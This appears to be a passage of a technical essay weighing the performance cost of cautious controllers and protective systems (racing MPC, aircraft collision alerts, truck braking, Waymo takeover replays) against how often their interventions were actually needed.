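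The speed lost to caution is unknown, because neither controller could slow down. Alsterda and colleagues acknowledge that slowing down may have been the simplest solution. Their controller sometimes overestimated the available grip, because it approximated the tire forces with straight lines, which are inaccurate on ice. Computing the second plan raised the average computing time from 4.5 to 11 milliseconds, still within the 20-millisecond control step. A later version, in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2021), steered a full-size vehicle around an obstacle that could suddenly move into its path.

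A more recent experiment is better suited to measuring lost speed. *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (2026) runs the same predictive controller with its friction value fixed for dry, wet or icy roads, and adds a fourth controller that estimates friction while driving. All four face the same track, which has a short dry start and then five sections with different grip. In a corner limited by grip, the icy setting's loss of speed follows from the square root of the friction ratio:

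| Actual friction | Cornering speed lost by assuming 0.3 | Does the wet setting (0.6) overestimate grip? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | yes |
| 0.4 | 13% | yes |
| 0.5 | 23% | yes |
| 0.7 | 35% | no |
| 0.8 | 39% | no |

The icy setting is the only one whose assumed grip never exceeds the road's actual grip, but it reduces cornering speed by more than a third on the two best surfaces. A controller that estimates friction correctly could recover that speed, but the estimate in this experiment starts at 1.0, the dry value, so the danger is in the first slippery section.

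### Lap times with and without caution

*Cautious NMPC with Gaussian Process Dynamics for Autonomous Miniature Race Cars* (Hewing, Liniger and Zeilinger, 2017) comes closest to measuring C in lap time. The simulated miniature car's parameters differed from the nominal model by up to 15%. The baseline controller used the wrong nominal model, and a reference controller used the true one. Two cautious controllers learned the model error from one lap of data and kept a margin from the track's edge that grew with the remaining uncertainty. One used all the data at every step, and the other used only a ten-point summary. The violation score is the average squared distance beyond the track limits, in thousandths.

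| Controller | Lap time, no noise | Lap time, noise | Violation, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 8.64 s | 8.76 s | 2.88 |
| Wrong model | 9.45 s | 9.55 s | 65.11 |
| Cautious, all data | 8.67 s | 8.80 s | 0.68 |
| Cautious, ten points | 8.76 s | 8.90 s | 1.20 |

With noise, the cautious controller with all the data was 0.5% slower than the reference, and its violation score was 76% lower. The wrong model made the car 9% slower and caused it to lose the track completely in eight of 200 runs. The averages exclude those eight runs. In this simulation, poor prediction of the car's own movement hurt performance far more than caution did.

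The version with all the data took about 100 milliseconds per step, too long for a car that needs a command every 30 milliseconds. The ten-point version was fast enough, but its laps were 1.6% slower than the reference's. The full version lost 0.04 seconds, so caution accounts for at most that much, and most of the ten-point version's loss came from summarizing the data in ten points. This would not hold if the full version's more accurate predictions offset some of the loss from caution.

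The controllers were also only mildly cautious. Their margin was one standard deviation of the predicted position, and a circle of that radius contains only 39% of a two-dimensional normal distribution. A 95% circle would be about 2.4 times as wide. The controllers applied the margin only to the first half of each plan. A controller that had to stay on the track under every possible disturbance would lose more than 0.5%, perhaps much more on a narrow track.

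*Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (2017) compared 20 laps under a nominal controller with 20 under a cautious one, using real miniature cars. The cautious controller was faster, averaging 9.61 seconds per lap against 10.32, with a best lap of 9.27 seconds against 9.65. The nominal controller reached higher top speeds but often braked too late for slow corners and hit the track boundaries. However, the nominal controller's model error was also more than twice as large, and it missed its 20-millisecond computing deadline in about a quarter of steps, while the cautious controller almost never did. Testing the cautious controller's learned model without its safety margin would show how much of the 0.71-second average improvement came from caution.

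General settings can also reduce speed. *The Edge of Disaster* (2022) compared one set of MPC parameters that worked on every track in a racing competition with parameters tuned to each track. The general settings were 10.5% slower at Thruxton (98.95 seconds against 89.52) and 3.2% slower at Anglesey. Neither version committed a safety infraction, so the general settings had no measured safety benefit on these two tracks. They would have an advantage on a track that nobody had tuned for, as with the general drone policy.

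Full-scale racing has produced fast laps but no comparison of this kind. The car in *LPV-MPC for Lateral Control in Full-Scale Autonomous Racing* (2026) completed 12 laps of an oval, the best in 34.18 seconds, and reached 72 m/s. It strayed up to 1.6 metres from its planned path, so the path has to stay at least that far from the wall.

Mechanical faults can entirely hide the effect of a controller's caution. In *er.autopilot 1.0* (2023), a car with a target speed of 77.7 m/s reached only 75.5 m/s at full throttle because a powertrain cable had come loose. *Motion Planning and Control for Multi Vehicle Autonomous Racing at High Speeds* (2022) describes the same kind of fault. A more cautious controller could have matched that car's lap time, since the engine limited its speed.

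### Waiting for a gap in traffic

At a junction, wide safety bounds increase the waiting time faster than they increase the required gap. Suppose cars pass at random, on average one every five seconds, so their rate is q = 0.2 per second. A car that needs a gap of T seconds and gets no help from other drivers waits on average

(e^(qT) − 1 − qT)/q seconds.

The second column shows waiting times, assuming that one driver in five gives way and that the waiting car goes as soon as one does.

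| Required gap | Mean wait, nobody gives way | Mean wait, one in five gives way |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 5.6 s | 3.8 s |
| 9 s | 16.2 s | 8.1 s |
| 12 s | 38.1 s | 12.7 s |

Suppose a 6-second gap in traffic is enough in practice, but a robust planner requires 12 seconds because an approaching car might accelerate hard. On a road where some drivers give way, the wider bound adds 9 seconds to the wait. If the planner also assumes that drivers who slow down won't yield, it waits another 25 seconds. With a 6-second gap, the same assumption would add less than 2 seconds. Poor prediction of other drivers therefore adds the most delay when the bounds are already wide. To separate the two losses, an experimenter would have to test both gap requirements with and without a model of yielding, and record the accepted gaps, waiting times and collisions for all four planners.

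Many simulators replay recorded traffic, which can't respond to the car under test. Other drivers give way only where they did in the recording, so doubling the required gap appears to add 33 seconds instead of 9. The simulation also exaggerates the danger of an assertive planner, because a recorded car will drive into a merging one where a real driver would have braked lightly. Both C and G are therefore overestimated, and the break-even frequency could be wrong in either direction. Simulated drivers who always yield would cause the opposite errors.

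Recordings caused a subtler problem in Trautman's first test of the cooperative planner, which used video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. In each of ten runs, the planners received the start and goal of a real person who had walked through the crowd. The noncooperative planner's paths were about 9% longer than the cooperative planner's, yet it came within the 13-pixel safety distance of pedestrians twice, compared with once for the cooperative planner. But the recorded crowd had already made room for the real person. A planner that expected this gap would find it even if nobody would have stepped aside for a robot, while a planner that took another route met people who couldn't avoid it. Trautman recognized that a real test needed people who could react, and moved the experiment to the dining hall.

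## Records of how often the protection was needed

An operating log records what happened after a protective system intervened, but not what would have happened otherwise. If an aircraft climbs on command and passes safely above another, the log looks the same whether the two would have collided or missed each other by 500 feet. Interventions are therefore easy to count, but the number that prevented harm has to be estimated, usually by replaying each event in a simulator without the intervention.

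### Weighing interventions against harm

Suppose a system intervenes N times at a cost of c each, and n of those interventions were necessary, each avoiding harm H. The interventions cost Nc in total and avoid harm worth nH, so the protection pays when

H/c > N/n.

With N = 1,000 and n = 5, the harm must exceed 200 times the cost of an intervention. This follows from the introduction's break-even rule with p = n/N, C = c and G = H − c.

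The threshold is very sensitive to errors in n. Five necessary cases are compatible with an expected number from about 1.6 to 11.7, which puts the threshold between 86 and 617. Replay errors can matter even more. If a simulator wrongly classifies 1% of the 995 needless interventions as necessary, n rises from 5 to 15 and the threshold falls from 200 to 67. If the replays find no necessary cases, the expected number could be as high as 3, so the threshold is probably above 333 but otherwise unknown.

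### Aircraft collision alerts

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, when it predicts that another aircraft will come too close. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) reports 1,256 initial advisories in over nine million flight hours of European radar data, or about one per 7,200 hours. For a validation exercise, the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research partnership, assumed one advisory per 800 hours, with half of them operationally undesired. The radar figure is probably the better guide because it is a count, although the researchers filtered out very short advisories.

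Trends in these counts also need a denominator, such as the number of flights. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation regulator FOCA, notes that reported advisories have been more frequent since 2022. More traffic, more diligent reporting or more dangerous flying could each explain the rise.

*Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) examined 36,689 advisories from the airspace around major airports in five areas of the United States. In 66% of cases the aircraft passed about 500 feet apart vertically, and in another 7% about 1,000 feet apart. Both distances are normal and safe under US rules, so about three quarters of the advisories may have been unnecessary, and some of the remaining quarter were also unnecessary. The researchers measured these distances after pilots had had a chance to respond,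 so a few of the aircraft might otherwise have come closer.

Many of these advisories occur because the alert threshold deliberately overlaps with legal separation. TCAS can issue an advisory when it predicts a vertical separation of less than 600 feet, while US rules allow some aircraft to pass 500 feet apart. The designers wanted to warn pilots against changing height with traffic so close. Such a warning causes little disruption, since the pilot only has to keep flying as before. Olszta and Olson cite monitoring studies in which 40% to 45% of advisories required no change of path, about 20% required a slower climb or descent, and about 35% told the pilot to climb or descend.

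An advisory that a pilot ignores gives some idea of what happens without the intervention. *What's going on up there?*, Drozdowski and Michalski's article on the European data, reports that pilots followed only 38% of the 1,176 advisories that lasted long enough to assess, and ignored or did the opposite of 58%, or about 680. Even if all 680 encounters ended safely, they would show only that fewer than about one advisory in 230 was necessary. Pilots may also have ignored advisories mainly when they could see that the other aircraft was no danger.

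### Fewer advisories with ACAS Xa

A better estimate of need comes from EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), which compares TCAS with its successor, ACAS Xa. The researchers started with more than 12 million flight hours of radar data and removed the effect of recorded advisories from the flight paths. The data still contained too few dangerous encounters to evaluate the systems directly.

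They therefore built a statistical model from 22,876 encounters in which aircraft passed within half a nautical mile of each other horizontally. They reasoned that only chance had kept these aircraft from meeting. The model generated millions of similar encounters with a horizontal distance below 500 feet, and the researchers simulated them with and without each system.

The simulated encounters represent about 30 billion flight hours. Without either system, they would have included 3,835 near mid-air collisions (aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically), or one per 7.8 million hours. In a separate test, the researchers replayed real radar encounters under both systems.

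| | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories in the replayed encounters | 1,624 | 638 |
| Encounters with at least one advisory | 1,376 | 572 |
| Flight hours per encounter with an advisory | about 8,700 | about 21,000 |
| Such encounters per near-collision expected without a system | about 900 | about 370 |
| Near-collision risk remaining | 4.9% | 3.7% to 4.2% |

The ratios of 900 and 370 are only rough estimates of N/n, because they combine the two data sets and rest on the assumption that the replays include every encounter in the 12 million hours that would have triggered an advisory.

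Some near-collisions would also have ended without a collision. If one in ten would have become a collision, the ratios would be about 9,000 and 3,700. Suppose each encounter with an advisory costs $1,000 in fuel, delay and controllers' time. That is probably too high, because many advisories require no change of path. Even at the higher ratio, TCAS would save money if a collision did more than $9 million of damage, and a single airliner can cost more than that.

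ACAS Xa reduced both the number of advisories and the remaining risk. Some of TCAS's caution therefore added no protection, much as a max-min policy can be dominated by another policy. But in the radar data, ACAS Xa gave no corrective advisory in 13 of the 86 very close encounters, compared with two for TCAS. EUROCONTROL found that these omissions had no substantial effect on collision risk. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS was slightly more effective when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system.

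Holland (2013) found that an earlier version of ACAS X issued 59% fewer advisories than TCAS but only 28% fewer disruptive ones. If the disruptive advisories account for most of the performance loss, the average loss per advisory (c) rises as the number of advisories (N) falls, so the total loss falls proportionally less than N.

### Automatic braking on trucks

Crash-avoidance systems on trucks intervene far more often, though usually only with a warning. *Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (2016) followed 169 drivers and 150 trucks for a year. The systems activated 885,000 times in about 85,000 hours, or about ten times an hour, according to Transport Topics' *Zero Rear-End Crashes in CAS Field Test, NHTSA Says*. FleetOwner (2016) gives 110,000 hours, which would make the rate about eight an hour. In a study of newer systems, the US road safety agency NHTSA (2025) recorded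 236,665 activations for hazards ahead or behind in 1.89 million miles, or one every eight miles.

These totals can't be used to measure how often the protection was needed. *Using Naturalistic Data to Evaluate Heavy Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems Performance*, by Svenson, Grove and colleagues, sorts activations into false ones with no potential threat, advisory ones with a possible threat, and imminent ones in a real and immediate conflict. Even an imminent activation may have been unnecessary, because the driver might have braked in time. Transport Topics also quotes a complaint about false alerts and false interventions.

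FMCSA (2020), the US regulator of commercial trucking, cites a separate study's estimate that automatic braking on all heavy trucks would avoid 5,294 crashes and 55 deaths a year. If these trucks drive 300 billion miles a year, that is one avoidable crash per 57 million miles. At NHTSA's activation rate, the systems would activate very roughly seven million times for each crash avoided.

If avoiding a crash is worth $500,000, the average activation can cost no more than about 7 cents. A short warning sound might well cost less, but hard braking on a busy motorway would cost more. The warnings and the braking events therefore need separate values of N, n and c.

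An intervention can also reduce harm without preventing the crash. *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes crashes in which trucks with front crash prevention still hit other vehicles but lost more than half their speed between the warning or automatic braking and the impact. Halving the speed removes three quarters of the kinetic energy, so n should include such cases, with H set to the harm that the intervention removed.

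### Replayed takeovers of automated cars

Test drivers in automated cars can take over at any time, and Waymo has estimated how many takeovers prevented a collision. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator in the driver's seat. For each disengagement, meaning any event that ended automated driving, Waymo ran the car's software from the moment before the takeover to simulate where the car would have gone. If the simulated path crossed another road user's recorded path, Waymo replaced that person's recorded movement with a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision.

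The second step partly corrects the problem with recorded traffic. In one example, the automated car slows for a pedestrian who doesn't intend to cross, so the operator takes over and resumes the original speed. The driver behind never has to brake in the recording, so the model has to simulate the braking that would have followed if the operator hadn't taken over.

Fewer than 0.1% of disengagements led to a simulated contact, and there were 29 such contacts. There must therefore have been more than 29,000 disengagements, at least one every 210 miles on average, so N/n, the number of disengagements per contact, is above 1,000. Only five of the contacts were severe enough that an airbag would be expected to deploy, so the ratio is above 5,800 for contacts that severe.

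Schwall and colleagues say that only a tiny fraction of disengagements happened for safety reasons, so the N/n for protective takeovers must be much lower than 1,000. The total number of disengagements isn't enough to calculate it.

The number of necessary takeovers also depends on how the simulations model other drivers. The model gives a single response to each situation, although real response times vary. If one in every thousand takeovers judged harmless would have ended in contact with an inattentive driver, the number of necessary takeovers would at least double. Schwall and colleagues call these simulations informative but not definitive.

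Unnecessary stops can cause harm, so the loss from a needless stop, c, should include the chance of being hit. In 14 of Waymo's 18 actual contacts, another vehicle hit the automated car from behind, eight times while the car was stopped. The cars may have stopped for a red light or a queue, and rear-end collisions also make up 34% of US crashes, so these contacts don't show that the cars were too cautious.

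Cars without an operator have no takeovers to count. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles driven without an operator through June 2026, but mileage alone doesn't show how many stops were needless. To estimate N/n, one would need to list the stops and replay each one with a less cautious planner.

### Safety filters and plant limits

A safety filter on a robot checks each command and replaces it if the command looks dangerous. Its intervention rate depends on how engineers group the replacements. If a filter changes 50 commands in one second to steer around a chair, those changes amount to one meaningful intervention. EUROCONTROL similarly counts all the advisories that one aircraft receives in an encounter as one.

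In simulation, engineers can measure whether an intervention was needed by returning to the moment just before it and continuing without the filter. For He and colleagues' running quadruped, adding the recovery policy prevented about 16 collisions per 100 runs, but the collision rates don't include how often the policy took over. If it took over once in half the runs, N/n would be about 3. That would be far lower than for aircraft, mainly because the test area was so crowded.

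A margin in a chemical plant has no separate interventions to count, so N is the number of hours in which it restricts the controller. In the earlier reactor example, widening the margin from 3.3 to 6 degrees cost 27 an hour and prevented a violation in 4.9% of hours. N/n is therefore about 21, and the wider margin is worth its cost if an hour above the limit causes more than about 555 in damage.

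An audit would replace the assumed temperature distribution with recorded deviations. If the wider margin prevented a violation in only 0.5% of hours, the break-even damage would rise to 5,400. The auditor would first have to check how often the controller reached its tightened limit, since a margin reduces performance very little when the plant is running cooler for other reasons. The audit should also include hours when operators switched the controller off. They probably do this most often during start-ups and disturbances, when a margin is most likely to be needed.

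These robot and plant ratios are only illustrations, because both calculations rely on assumed frequencies instead of operating records.

### Comparing operating records with design ranges

MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) reports one close encounter between aircraft per 61.3 flight hours in its US model, compared with one per 431.5 hours in European studies. A system designed for one region may therefore have a very different N/n in the other.

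EUROCONTROL tested both average and worst-case performance. Its main model generates encounters in proportion to their estimated frequency, to measure how much risk the system removes in normal traffic. A second model tests whether the system fails badly in a known dangerous situation. It contains only vertical chases, which are rare but very demanding encounters where one aircraft climbs or descends after another and manoeuvres can thwart the advisory. Many robot benchmarks report similar average and worst-case scores but have no operating records with which to weight their conditions.

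The need for protection can also be constant. The Delft drones trained without randomization failed in every real flight, so p was 100%. M2TD3, with break-even weights of 25% on Walker and 46% on Ant, would be hard to justify if the condition it protects against were as rare as a near-collision. Collision avoidance is still justified because H is enormous compared with c. For a small robot that can fall without damage, trouble would have to be much more frequent to justify the same caution.

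For a controller that is always cautious, the most useful record is of the disturbances themselves. Bahnam and colleagues measured the forces on their racing drone, which mostly stayed within 30% of the model. An operator could collect the same data over many flights and calculate how often the measurements exceeded each training range. A range twice as wide as anything recorded might still be reasonable, but the designer would have to justify it by the size of the possible harm.

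### Rare harm and quiet records

Protection that is rarely needed can still be worthwhile, because preventing one disaster can outweigh thousands of needless interventions. This argument is sound when someone has estimated how often such disasters would happen and how much harm they would do, as with TCAS. Without those estimates, it could justify any amount of caution, since a designer can always imagine a worse disaster. The argument should also account for harm caused by the interventions. In simulation, both aircraft systems occasionally caused near-collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

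A record may also show few incidents because the caution prevented them. The truck field study identified no rear-end crashes of the type the systems target in over 3 million miles. The systems might have prevented some, but at the assumed rate of one avoidable crash per 57 million miles, the expected number without them was only about 0.05, so the absence of crashes is almost no evidence of whether they did.

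Aviation records are longer but have the same problem. Katz (2025) plots the mid-air collision rate as a ten-year moving average, which suits such rare events. On EUROCONTROL's estimates, there would be an average of 1.5 near-collisions in 12 million flight hours without a collision avoidance system, and fewer than 0.1 with TCAS. The chance of seeing none would be 22% without the system and 93% with it. A record with no near-collisions would therefore favour TCAS, but it would be only about four times as likely with the system as without it.

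A record without collisions can also hide a growing danger. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the airliner's TCAS worked as designed, but altitude limits prevented it from issuing a resolution advisory so close to the ground.

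FlightGlobal reports that the NTSB found 15,214 earlier events in which helicopters and commercial aircraft came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Helicopters also triggered at least one TCAS advisory a month. The NTSB listed the aviation regulator's failure to regularly review available data as part of the probable cause. Even an advisory that prevented no collision could have been useful for identifying a dangerous route.

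The accident has reopened the question of where to switch off the protection. *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops* (Niles) reports that the airline crew had about one second to react, and that a newer system, ACAS Xr, would have given them about eight. The NTSB says that a proposed law would require the regulator to evaluate whether ACAS Xa's altitude limits can feasibly be lowered, but that this requirement doesn't fully implement its recommendations.

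If a system had issued an advisory in all 15,214 events and prevented only this collision, N/n would be about 15,000. If each advisory interrupted a landing at a cost of $2,000, the total would be about $30 million, which seems a small price for saving 67 lives. But this airport was chosen because a collision happened there, so the ratio across all airports could be much higher. Sudden manoeuvres near the ground also carry risk.

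Where failures do little harm, experimenters can measure directly how often the protection is needed by switching it off in a random share of episodes. A building operator could do this with a comfort margin, and a warehouse operator could do it with slow, padded robots. Airlines can't, so they have to rely on near-misses and replays.
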